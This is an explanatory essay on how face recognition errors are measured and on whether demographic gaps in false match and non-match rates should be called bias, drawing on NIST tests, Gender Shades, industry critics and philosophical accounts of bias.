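# Performance gaps and the definition of bias in face recognition research

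## How face recognition makes errors, and the words for unequal errors

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to decide whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police forces use it to look for an unknown face in a collection of mugshots. Every such system makes mistakes, and a large research literature asks whether the mistakes fall evenly on women and men, on the young and the old, and on people of different races. Two kinds of sentence run through that literature:

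- The system makes five times as many false matches in group B as in group A.
- The system is biased against group B.

The statement that a system's error rate is five times as high for group B as for group A reports a measurement, which anyone with the same software and photographs can repeat. The statement that the system is biased against group B adds a judgement that the system departs from what an unbiased system would do, to group B's disadvantage. Checking that judgement requires a criterion of bias, meaning a stated rule for what an unbiased system would do, and the five-to-one ratio doesn't supply one. The ratio also doesn't show whom the errors harm, which depends on the type of error and how the system is used. A false match on a phone lets a stranger in, while a false match on a watch list can get an innocent traveller detained. Missed matches can even help the person concerned.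 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that a high miss rate is an advantage to somebody committing visa fraud.

Some researchers use "bias" to mean a difference in error rates between groups. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) counts a system as biased against a group if its error rate for that group is substantially higher, and the survey *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020) defines bias similarly. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) uses "demographic bias" for measured differences and explicitly disclaims any moral judgement.

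A system could produce five times as many false matches for one group as for another because it compared five times as many pairs of faces from that group. Comparing the groups therefore requires a rate, and defining the rate requires specifying which faces the system compares with each other.

### From photograph to score

Face recognition software first finds the face in the image (detection), then rotates, crops and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions (alignment). A deep neural network converts the aligned face into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding or template. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs with identity labels so that it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The network has no built-in representation of any particular person,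 and it usually processes people who were not in its training photographs.

A second step compares two lists and produces a similarity score. One common choice is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

s(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |x| is the length of x. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

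In the last step, the system declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold chosen by the operator. A threshold only has meaning for one algorithm because each developer scales scores differently, as Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) noted of the five commercial algorithms they tested in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*. A score of 0.6 may be strong evidence of a match in one product and weak evidence in another.

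Measuring these error rates does not require comparing face embeddings. Öztürk and colleagues gave general-purpose AI models two face images and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both showed the same person. They then rescaled the answer and applied a threshold, so they could use the same error rates as for any other system.

A working installation also includes a camera, often a check for masks and other attempts at deception, a check on image quality, and sometimes a human reviewer at the end. Any of these can fail more often for some people than for others. Grother and colleagues give the example of a camera whose field of view is too narrow. It crops the top off a tall person's head, which may cause a rejection at almost any later stage.

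### Two error rates and one threshold

Researchers test a system on pairs of images that they already know show either the same person (a mated pair) or two different people (a non-mated pair). Older papers call these "genuine" and "impostor" pairs. In its biometrics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) prefers "mated" and "non-mated" because the test has nothing to do with anyone's intentions, and because randomly chosen strangers are a poor model of real impostors.

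Each kind of pair allows one kind of error. For a threshold T:

FMR(T) = (non-mated pairs with score ≥ T) / (all non-mated pairs)

FNMR(T) = (mated pairs with score < T) / (all mated pairs)

FMR is the false match rate and FNMR is the false non-match rate. If a system compares 10,000 non-mated pairs (images of two different people) from group A and wrongly matches 10, the FMR for group A is 0.1%. If it wrongly matches 50 of 10,000 such pairs from group B, the FMR for group B is 0.5%, five times as high.

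Both rates count only comparisons that the system completed. Suppose 1,000 people try to pass a gate under their own names. The camera software fails to find a face for 50 of them, and 19 of the remaining 950 score below the threshold. The FNMR is 19/950, or 2%, although 69 of the 1,000 people, or 6.9%, did not get through. A group whose faces the detector often misses can therefore have a low FNMR. For this reason, Grother and colleagues want reports to state both the size of a difference and the stage at which it arose.

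Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. Suppose the scores of non-mated pairs follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.20, and the scores of mated pairs follow one with a mean of 0.70, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. Non-mated pairs that score above the threshold are false matches, and mated pairs that score below it are false non-matches. A threshold of 0.40 produces an FMR of 2.28% and an FNMR of 0.13%. At 0.50, the FMR is 0.13% and the FNMR is 2.28%. At 0.60, the FMR falls to 0.003%, but the FNMR rises to 15.87%. At 0.45, both rates are 0.62%, a value that researchers call the equal error rate. Because the two curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. Only a better algorithm or better photographs can reduce both rates at once, by moving the curves apart or making them narrower.

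Operators almost universally choose a threshold at which the FMR is far below the FNMR, as Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. According to Grother and colleagues, typical FMR targets range from one in a hundred to one in a million.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between false matches and false non-matches across all thresholds. As the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, the curve plots the FMR on the horizontal axis and the share of mated pairs correctly matched (1 − FNMR) on the vertical axis. A good system's curve passes close to the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen mated pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-mated pair, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,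 and an AUC of 1 means that every mated pair scores higher than every non-mated pair. For the two hills above, the AUC is 0.9998. Good modern algorithms may make no errors on an easy set of photographs, in which case the AUC is 1 for every group and cannot show differences between groups.

The AUC has a more serious limitation for comparing groups because it does not depend on any particular threshold. Suppose the hills above belong to group A, and group B has hills of the same shape, both shifted 0.05 to the right. The two groups have identical ROC curves and therefore identical AUCs, but their error rates at any one threshold differ.

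| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.28% | 6.68% | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 2.28% | 0.62% |
| 0.60 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 15.87% | 6.68% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system makes between four and five times as many false matches per comparison in group B as in group A, and well under a third as many false non-matches. The table cannot show whether such a system is biased against B, against A, or against neither.

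### Searching a gallery

The comparison described so far, between two images, is called verification, or one-to-one comparison. For example, when a traveller presents a passport, the system checks the face at the gate against the photograph in the document. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares a face without a claimed name with a stored set of faces, called the gallery. The system returns either every candidate that scores at or above a threshold or a fixed number of the closest ones.

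Identification needs its own error rates, since the unit is now a search and not a pair. For a gallery of N people and a threshold T:

FPIR(N, T) = (searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate scoring ≥ T) / (all searches for people not in the gallery)

FNIR(N, T) = (searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person with a score ≥ T) / (all searches for people in the gallery)

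The first is the false positive identification rate. The second, the false negative identification rate, is often called the miss rate.

The size of the gallery matters a great deal for the FPIR, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. If a search amounts to N independent comparisons, each with the same FMR, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

A low FMR can still produce a high FPIR when the gallery is large. With a gallery of 10,000 faces, an FMR of one in 100,000 gives an FPIR of about 9.5%, and an FMR five times as high gives about 39%. With 100,000 faces, the FPIRs are 63% and 99%. The fivefold gap in one-to-one comparison therefore shrinks to roughly fourfold in the smaller gallery and about 1.6-fold in the larger one, while the number of people wrongly flagged rises steeply in both groups. The formula is only a first approximation. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's results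 page on demographic effects, warns that some search algorithms do not work as a series of one-to-one comparisons. For those algorithms, only a separate test of searching can measure the effect.

Some investigators set the threshold to zero and request a fixed number of the closest faces, such as fifty. Every search then returns candidates, so the FPIR is 100% for every group. Any inequality must come from which faces appear on the list and how the human reviewer uses it.

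### Recognition is not face analysis

Software that guesses a person's sex, age or mood from a photograph of their face also makes mistakes, and newspapers and researchers have often called it face recognition. Grother and colleagues use "face analysis" for anything that processes face images, and within it they separate classification (assigning a category, such as male or female) and estimation (assigning a quantity, such as age) from recognition.

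Gender classifiers and face recognition systems make different kinds of errors. A gender classifier looks at one image and picks from a short list of categories its developers built in. Its typical error rate is the share of women it labels as men, or the reverse. Because it doesn't compare two images, it has no mated or non-mated pairs, and so no false match rate (FMR) or false non-match rate (FNMR). A recognition system can be excellent at telling two women apart without classifying their gender, and a good gender classifier may be useless for telling them apart. A high error rate in one kind of system is therefore at most a reason to test the other.

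The confusion between gender classification and face recognition has persisted. Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that much of the talk about biased face recognition rested on two studies of gender classification. In 2026, Öztürk and colleagues still cited a study of commercial gender classifiers to show that face recognition with a single decision threshold can have unequal error rates, although they did say what kind of software the study tested.

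### Names for the gap

In the table above, group B's scores run 0.05 higher than group A's, and the two groups' error rates also differ. In 2019, John Howard, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Arun Vemury, researchers at a US government-backed biometrics laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security, gave these two inequalities separate names. Differential performance is a "difference in the genuine or imposter [score] distributions" (quoted in Grother et al.). A differential outcome occurs when an operator applies a threshold to turn the scores into decisions and the error rates differ between groups.

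The distinction is useful because one does not determine the other. The differential performance is the same in every row of the table, a shift of 0.05, but the ratio between the two groups' false match rates is 2.9 at a threshold of 0.40, 4.6 at 0.50 and 7.3 at 0.60. Grother and colleagues regard differences in scores as inconsequential unless they lead to different outcomes. That seems right for a system with a fixed threshold, but perhaps a little too dismissive otherwise, since an operator who plans to change the threshold needs the score distributions to predict how the change will affect each group.

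The terms' meanings began to vary after standards bodies adopted them, so readers have to check how each paper defines them. ISO (2021), in a technical report on demographic factors in biometrics, kept the original meanings, giving comparison scores as an example of differential performance and match rates as an example of differential outcomes. But the report's introduction uses "performance differentials" for unequal outcomes and decisions. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) credits Howard and his co-authors with the terms but describes them as a way to consider false positives and false negatives separately, which is a different distinction. ISO (2024), in a testing standard that Sirotin and Howard themselves co-edited, uses "differential performance" for gaps in error rates and a separate term for gaps in scores.

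"Demographic differential" has a more consistent meaning. ISO's 2022 vocabulary defines it as the extent of the difference in a system's outcome across "socially recognized sectors of the population". From here on, it means a measured difference in an error rate between demographic groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is fair.

"Differential outcome" can then mean a difference between groups in what happens to people when somebody uses the system, which the 2019 definition does not cover. A false match counts the same toward the FMR whether a border officer corrects it with a glance at the passport or it leads to an arrest.

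## What well-known studies measured and what they called bias

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products that guess whether a face is male or female. It is the study people most often cite as evidence of biased face recognition, although it did not test face recognition. Later studies did, and some of them found very large gaps between groups. But researchers, journalists and lobbyists have used the word "bias" for several different kinds of gap, including gaps in opposite directions.

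### *Gender Shades* and the 35% figure

Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by sex and by lighter or darker skin, then ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese developer Face++. The classifiers gave the wrong sex at these rates:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
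|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

People usually contrast IBM's error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women with its 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. This is a little unfair to the product, because a classifier can reduce its errors on men by labelling doubtful faces male, which increases its errors on women. Comparing darker-skinned with lighter-skinned women avoids this problem, and IBM's error rate is still almost five times as high for darker-skinned women. The Face++ classifier did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so darker skin did not raise its error rate for everyone.

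Buolamwini and Gebru presented their work as a way to evaluate bias, which they measured by comparing error rates between groups. This implies a criterion of equal accuracy, which is fairly clear for a product that does one task and can be wrong about each person in only one way.

Other people later misapplied the result to face recognition. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, last updated in July 2026, says that people wrongly cite the study as showing that face recognition "misidentifies" dark-skinned women nearly 35% of the time. The association is a trade body whose members sell the technology, but it is right on this point. Random guessing would misclassify gender half the time, so a 35% error rate is poor but better than chance, whereas a recognition system that falsely matched 35% of non-mated pairs would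 be useless.

The association also reports that IBM challenged the result, saying that its own replication suggested an error rate of 3.5%. Grother and colleagues record that IBM responded to the study by producing a better algorithm, so the two figures may describe different software, and the replication doesn't necessarily refute the original result.

### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

Grother and colleagues ran their 2019 test for NIST partly to see whether face recognition systems had performance gaps like those Buolamwini and Gebru had measured in gender classifiers. They tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. Only the mugshots had race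 labels. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough proxy for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration application photographs, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates and people born in Eastern Europe the lowest. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false matches per comparison for women as for men, and the rates were also higher for children and the elderly. Among the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates.

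The pattern for missed matches (false non-matches) was different. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates, and Asian and American Indian people had the highest. In the border photographs, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. The claim that the algorithms were "biased against Black people" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the type of error, and it would be false for missed matches in the mugshots.

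In the NIST study, Grother and colleagues found the hundredfold gap between countries of birth in the application photographs, not between Black and white Americans. According to the Security Industry Association, however, critics claimed that the study found African Americans up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

The gaps did not appear in every product. Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Several one-to-many algorithms, including products from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable gap in false positives. The researchers refused to average results across algorithms because an operator typically uses only one. They compared doing so to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

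Grother and colleagues called all of these gaps "demographic differentials". They did not investigate the causes, and they noted that nobody had formally specified how large a differential would be tolerable in any biometric application. The study therefore contains a huge number of measurements but no criterion of bias. The omission is deliberate and seems defensible, because a testing laboratory doesn't know where its readers will install the software. However, one heading does include the phrase "potential sources of bias".

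### The results as they stand in late 2026

NIST has continued the tests and now publishes summary figures for each algorithm. For one-to-one comparison, it divides people into fifty groups by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth, and compares each person only with others in the same group. It sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000, then looks at how far each group's rate differs from the overall rate.

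NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide presentation updated in December 2025, gives results for one algorithm at one fixed threshold. The algorithm falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The highest rate is over 200 times the lowest.

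Much of that ratio comes from comparing old women with young men. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed results for the same algorithm and threshold using only men aged 20 to 35. The false match rate was about one in 24,000 for pairs of men from Poland and one in 1,550 for pairs from Ghana, roughly a fifteenfold gap. The two presentations' figures for Polish men also differ by half, which suggests that the exact ratios are unreliable.

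For one-to-many searches, NIST uses a gallery of about 350,000 people and 858,098 search photographs. It sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false candidate. Its presentation highlights a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women, which would mean that around 40% of such searches return the wrong person. It also highlights a 19-fold gap for West African women, and a much better result in which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

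These ratios partly reflect who is in the gallery. It contains 94,115 women from East Asia, 27,994 from Eastern Europe and 10,675 from West Africa, and false matches in this test mostly occur between people from the same region. An East Asian woman therefore has over three times as many chances of a false match as an Eastern European woman, and a West African woman has fewer than half as many. NIST's approximate correction is to divide each group's false positive rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery:

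- East Asian women: 200 × 27,994 / 94,115 ≈ 60
- West African women: 19 × 27,994 / 10,675 ≈ 50

The gaps of 200 and 19 per search become about 60 and 50 per comparison. The per-search figures measure what would happen to people searched against this gallery, while the per-comparison figures measure how well the algorithm distinguishes faces. NIST warns that its per-search figures do not apply to other galleries.

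It is hard to say whether the gaps have shrunk since 2019. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a trade news report on a 2022 NIST draft, said that they had shrunk but that the amount was difficult to measure. In a December 2025 presentation, NIST credited some developers with addressing the problem but still concluded that leading algorithms "generally distribute errors unevenly across demographics". In his June 2026 talk, Grother said that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the photographs are good enough and the person is in the database, but he listed demographics among the caveats. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the disparities remained in NIST's latest one-to-one results.

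### How researchers use the word

Face recognition researchers sometimes define bias, usually as a difference in accuracy. In *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested four algorithms on East Asian and white faces. They use "race bias" for differences in an algorithm's accuracy between faces of different races. They wanted to distinguish this from the long-known finding that people recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races, which is an interaction between the viewer's race and the race of the face.

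Cavazos and colleagues also give a reason to expect equal accuracy, which most people who use the word "bias" do not. Human skill with faces depends on experience, and people of every race become good at telling apart the faces they grow up with. They conclude that faces of all races should be equally recognisable to a system that uses the right features for each. If so, a gap is evidence that the system uses the wrong features for at least one race. But Kotwal and Marcel mention researchers who still found gaps after balancing their training photographs by race, and who therefore suspect that some ethnic groups are inherently harder for algorithms to recognise.

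Defining bias as a difference in accuracy leaves open which measure of accuracy to use. Krishnapriya and colleagues compared mugshots of 10,350 African Americans and 2,769 white people, and found more false matches but fewer missed matches among the African Americans. Cavazos and colleagues, describing the same study, say that its two best algorithms performed best on African American faces, and then cite the differing false match rates as further evidence of race bias. Both descriptions can be true, but "race bias" here covers a system that does better on Black faces by one measure and worse by another, so the reader has to work out who is at a disadvantage.

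Older results make the direction of the gap even less predictable. Cavazos and colleagues review several tests from the 2000s in which algorithms were more accurate for most non-white groups than for white people. They also describe a 2011 comparison in which Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces.

Surveys of the field define bias in broadly the same way. Drozdowski and colleagues, in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), call an algorithm biased when it works significantly differently for different groups and thereby privileges or disadvantages some of them. The second half of that definition requires more than a gap, because a higher rate of missed matches can favour the group that has it, as when a system checks for visa fraud. Yucer and colleagues, in *Racial Bias within Face Recognition* (2025), first discuss what "race"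 means and how studies sort people into racial groups, then review each stage of a recognition system. Defining the groups is also difficult, but even a precise definition doesn't settle how the system should treat them.

Kotwal and Marcel disclaim any moral judgement and explain that they use "demographic bias" to match common usage. They also point out that authors commonly assume, but rarely mention, that the groups differ only in demographics. If many people in one group wear face masks and nobody in the other does, the comparison measures the effect of the masks. The assumption may also fail for NIST's mugshots. Grother and colleagues warn that the racial differences in missed matches might come from differences in the time between each person's two photographs, because faces change with age.

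It is difficult to keep moral judgement out of research on bias. Kotwal and Marcel open their review with the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false match, and say that unequal performance can have far-reaching consequences in policing, border control and hiring. These are reasons to care about harm, but their definition of bias covers differences of any kind, harmful or not. The review does not connect this neutral definition to its moral motive.

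Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues documented the same mismatch in language-processing research. For *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), they read 146 papers about "bias" and found that the papers' motivations were often vague, inconsistent and lacking in moral reasoning. About a fifth of the papers gave the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

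There doesn't appear to be a comparable count for face recognition, so the claim that "many" of its papers leave bias undefined rests on surveys and examples. The examples support the narrower claim that prominent authors define bias as a performance gap between groups but usually don't say which type of error matters, how large a gap is too large, or why the groups should be equal.

### What can be said for calling a gap bias

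Someone who calls unequal error rates "bias" could defend the term by saying that equal error rates are a criterion anyone can check. A system meets it if it makes each kind of error equally often in every group. This defense is fair, and in some settings it is enough. Grother and colleagues note that impostors almost never turn up at some access-control systems, so only the false non-match rate matters. An employer who installs such a system at the office door can reasonably ask for equal false non-match rates and call any substantial departure bias.

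The criterion for fairness is less precise when false matches and false non-matches both matter. Kotwal and Marcel say that a fair system should ideally have "similar error rates or comparable score distributions", but groups with different score distributions can have similar error rates, so a system could be fair by the first criterion and unfair by the second.

A second, more practical reply is that an operator can have good reason to act on a gap before anyone knows its cause or agrees on what to call it. For example, NIST advises operators to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate, which they can do without a theory of bias.

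The operator does need one to judge the result. Take the invented system from the previous section, in which group B's scores run 0.05 higher than group A's, and raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55:

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| FMR, group A | 0.13% | 0.023% |
| FMR, group B | 0.62% | 0.13% |
| FNMR, group A | 2.28% | 6.68% |
| FNMR, group B | 0.62% | 2.28% |

Group B now has about a fifth as many false matches, as the operator wanted. But the ratio between the groups' false match rates has risen from 4.6 to 5.8, and group A's members fail to match about three times as often as before. The operator has reduced bias if it is defined as the number of false matches in the worst-off group, but increased it if it is defined as the ratio. There are good reasons to act early, but the operator still needs a criterion for bias.

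NIST tries to avoid the word "bias". Its December 2025 presentation calls "demographic differential" more precise than "bias", which has different meanings in statistics, sociology, engineering and AI. But the presentation also calls differences in error rates "the heart of the bias issue" and refers readers to summary "bias" measures, with the word in quotation marks. NIST seems to find the word hard to avoid when explaining its work to the public. News reports can drop the distinction. NIST's 2022 draft had "Summarizing Demographic Differentials" in its title, but Biometric Update reported that the agency wanted feedback on measuring bias.

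### The critics of the word

Some writers object to calling the gaps bias because they think the gaps are small or harmless. Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, makes the fullest case in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022). He argues that talk of bias has turned an engineering problem into a moral one. He attributes most of the gaps to poor lighting and too few training photographs of minorities, and says both problems have technical fixes.

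The reported figures show progress. In a 2012 study, the best commercial systems matched about 94.5% of photographs of men, of white people and of middle-aged people, but 89.5% of those of women and 88.7% of those of Black people. By 2019, US Customs and Border Protection had cut its error rate for women from 1.7% to 0.2% in two years, and found travellers' citizenship, its proxy for race, had a "negligible" effect.

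These figures concern missed matches, but NIST had reported in 2019 that the large gaps were in false matches, a finding Baker does not discuss. He rightly says of the 2012 study that a system which is worse at finding a group's true matches need not cause more false arrests in that group. The same reasoning weakens his own argument, because better success at finding true matches doesn't show that the gap in false matches has closed.

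Baker also says that software in actual use reports a match only when it assigns a high probability, often 95%. But NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match, and some police searches apply no threshold, as the previous section explained. Baker's other safeguard is a human who checks the result. That check depends on how well people compare faces, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that some do it badly.

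Baker's best argument is an analogy to drugs, many of which work somewhat better in men than in women, though nobody condemns them as sexist. Doctors adjust the dose, and the most dangerous drugs carry warnings. The analogy is persuasive against the idea that a gap proves prejudice, but much less persuasive as a reason to relax about gaps, since doctors can adjust a dose only if somebody has measured the difference and told them. By the same reasoning, a face recognition product should come with its error rates for each group.

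Baker's argument is weak where it shifts from one sense of "bias" to another. He treats the accusation as one of racism, shows that lighting and training data explain the gap better than racism does, and concludes that the problem is modest. But the size of a gap does not depend on whether prejudice caused it. Researchers who call every gap "bias" invite this reply, because the word sounds like an accusation even when they may not be making one.

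The Security Industry Association also uses "bias" in more than one sense, though in a different way. Near the end of its page, it defines "bias" in parentheses as accuracy that varies across demographic groups. By that definition, NIST's tables show many instances of bias. Yet the association also writes that one part of the NIST evaluation "finds no evidence of demographic bias".

One claim is that each of the top 100 algorithms is over 99.5% accurate for Black men, white men, Black women and white women, with accuracy usually lowest for white men. The association measures accuracy as the share of mated pairs that the system correctly matches at a set false match rate, and the chart it reproduces compares the groups at equal false match rates. Grother and colleagues criticised this method in 2019. A real system has one threshold for everybody, and comparing groups at equal false match rates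 hides any gap in false matches. The method would show no difference between the two groups in the invented system above, since their ROC curves are identical.

The page also says that the top 100 algorithms were at least 97.2% accurate even for the worst of fifty groups, West African women aged 65 to 99. It doesn't say which error this describes, but NIST's summary figures use fifty groups only for false matches, so the claim presumably means a false match rate of up to 2.8% in that group. NIST sets the threshold in those tests to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. If that reading is right, the rate for this group can be over 900 times the overall rate.

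The association's third claim, that visa fraud inflated the 2019 results for people from Somalia, is stronger. If one man applies under two names, the test counts his photographs as a non-mated pair and records a false match when an algorithm correctly recognises him. The association says that NIST has since excluded the Somali data. Errors of this kind can create a demographic gap where the software has none, and anyone who tests on government records should check for them. They probably do not explain all of the gaps, since Grother's June 2026 results do not include Somalia and still show them.

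Others base the argument on low error rates. In an earlier paper, the Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says that the most accurate algorithms "did not display a significant demographic bias". It cites 17 verification algorithms with false non-match rates of at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men. These figures do not measure false matches, and the quoted phrase leaves "significant" undefined, just as ITIF's opponents leave "bias" undefined.

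NIST presents this objection on a slide headed "So what?" and answers it with the effect of gallery size, described in the previous section. If comparisons are independent, a search against 50 other people from the same group would produce a false match about half the time at a false match rate of one in 72, and about 0.3% of the time at one in 16,000. A rate that looks harmless for unlocking a phone can therefore be a serious problem in a database search. The objection still holds for some uses, especially one-to-one checks where impostors are rare.

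The critics' objections to particular tests are stronger. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to search for 535 members of Congress among 25,000 arrest photographs. The software falsely matched 28 members, 11 of them people of colour. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress, so the false match rate was roughly 10% for them and 4% for white members. The Security Industry Association objects that the ACLU used a confidence setting of 80%, when Amazon recommended 99% for police work. Amazon later ran a similar test at 99% with 850,000 photographs and reported no false matches.

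The objection refutes the claim that police who followed Amazon's advice would have seen these errors. It does not show that the groups have equal error rates at the 99% setting, because 535 searches are too few to compare rates that low. The ACLU had found a gap at one setting and Amazon had found no errors at another, and people on both sides used these results to say whether the software was "biased" without agreeing which setting should count.

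### Questions to ask of a paper that reports bias

Grother and colleagues listed what a report on demographic differences should contain, including the system's purpose, the type of error, the threshold, the group with the higher error rate and the consequences of a mistake. The list below adapts theirs and adds the two questions about equivalence and the criterion.

- Did the researchers test recognition, or a classifier that guesses sex, age or something else?
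- Which error differs between the groups, and what happened to the other one?
- Did every group face the same threshold, and is it one that an operator would use?
- Which people did the researchers compare with each other, and how many came from each group?
- Are the groups alike in photograph quality, time between photographs and accuracy of identity records?
- What would the system have to do for the authors to call it unbiased?
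- Who is worse off because of the gap, and in what use of the system?

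## Choosing the criterion that makes a gap count as bias

Calling something biased implies that it departs from a standard. Danks and London (2017) use the word this way in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* and point out that the same thing can depart from one standard and meet another. They cite figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions depart from the make-up of the population, so both show a statistical bias. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and what produced the present one, which can't be determined from the percentages. Danks and London therefore consider it "uninformative" to say only that an algorithm is biased, without specifying which norm it violates and whether the violation is objectionable.

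Other definitions of bias include a moral judgement. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum reserved the word for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly. They considered discrimination unfair if it denied people a good, or gave them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. The definition in most of the surveys would count a fivefold gap in false match rates as bias on its own, but under Friedman and Nissenbaum's, someone must also show that the gap leads to bad outcomes and has no reasonable grounds.

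In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) holds that objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. Johnson (2024) notes in *Varieties of Bias* that this account helps explain why people so often accuse each other of bias, because they disagree about which norms are genuine and each side judges the other by its own. The trade association and NIST are in roughly this position. They apply different standards to the same products, since the association compares groups at equal false match rates and NIST compares them at one threshold.

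A reviewer of Kelly's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers a counterexample. A basketball referee always blames the attacking player for a collision, even when the defender has stepped into the attacker's path, and he makes this mistake equally often for both teams. He departs systematically from the rules, but he seems incompetent rather than biased. Similarly, a face recognition system that falsely matches one in fifty pairs in every group is bad but not biased against anybody. For demographic bias, the norm has to compare groups. Kelly and his reviewer both discuss such a norm, the old principle that one should treat cases alike when they are alike in the relevant respect.

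Johnson also describes a neutral sense of "bias", meaning any assumption that lets a system draw a conclusion from incomplete evidence. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above. A face recognition network has to ignore some differences between photographs, such as lighting, and give weight to others, so every such network is biased in this sense and would be useless otherwise. However, Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing any non-pejorative sense of "bias", and Kelly has replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). If Berker is right, readers may be unable to take the word neutrally when a researcher calls every gap "bias", even if the researcher disclaims any criticism.

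### Equally able students and equally hard pairs

The principle of treating like cases alike gives no guidance until someone says which cases are alike. Designers of school and aptitude tests have worked on this problem for decades. They use "impact" for a difference between groups in how often people answer a question correctly. They use "differential item functioning" for something narrower, a question that works differently for people of equal ability. A question is free of it if, at every level of ability θ,

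P(correct | ability θ, group A) = P(correct | ability θ, group B)

Suppose, as an invented example, that students are either strong or weak in mathematics, and three groups answer the same question:

| | Strong students who answer correctly | Weak students who answer correctly | Share of strong students | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Group B | 90% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
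| Group C | 80% | 40% | 75% | 70% |

Groups A and B differ by ten points overall, but equally able students in the two groups are equally likely to answer the question correctly. Groups A and C have the same overall result, but a student in group C is less likely to answer correctly than an equally able student in group A, perhaps because the wording relies on something that group C's students seldom come across. So an overall gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for a question to be faulty. Before calling the question biased, test designers also judge whether the source of the difference between equally able students is related to what the test is meant to measure.

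In face recognition, the pair of photographs takes the place of the student, and "equally able" becomes something like "equally hard to judge". This is fairly easy to define for mated pairs, which are about equally hard if their photographs have similar lighting, pose and sharpness and were taken a similar number of years apart. If group B's paired photographs were taken ten years apart and group A's two years apart, a higher false non-match rate (FNMR) in group B may be impact rather than bias.

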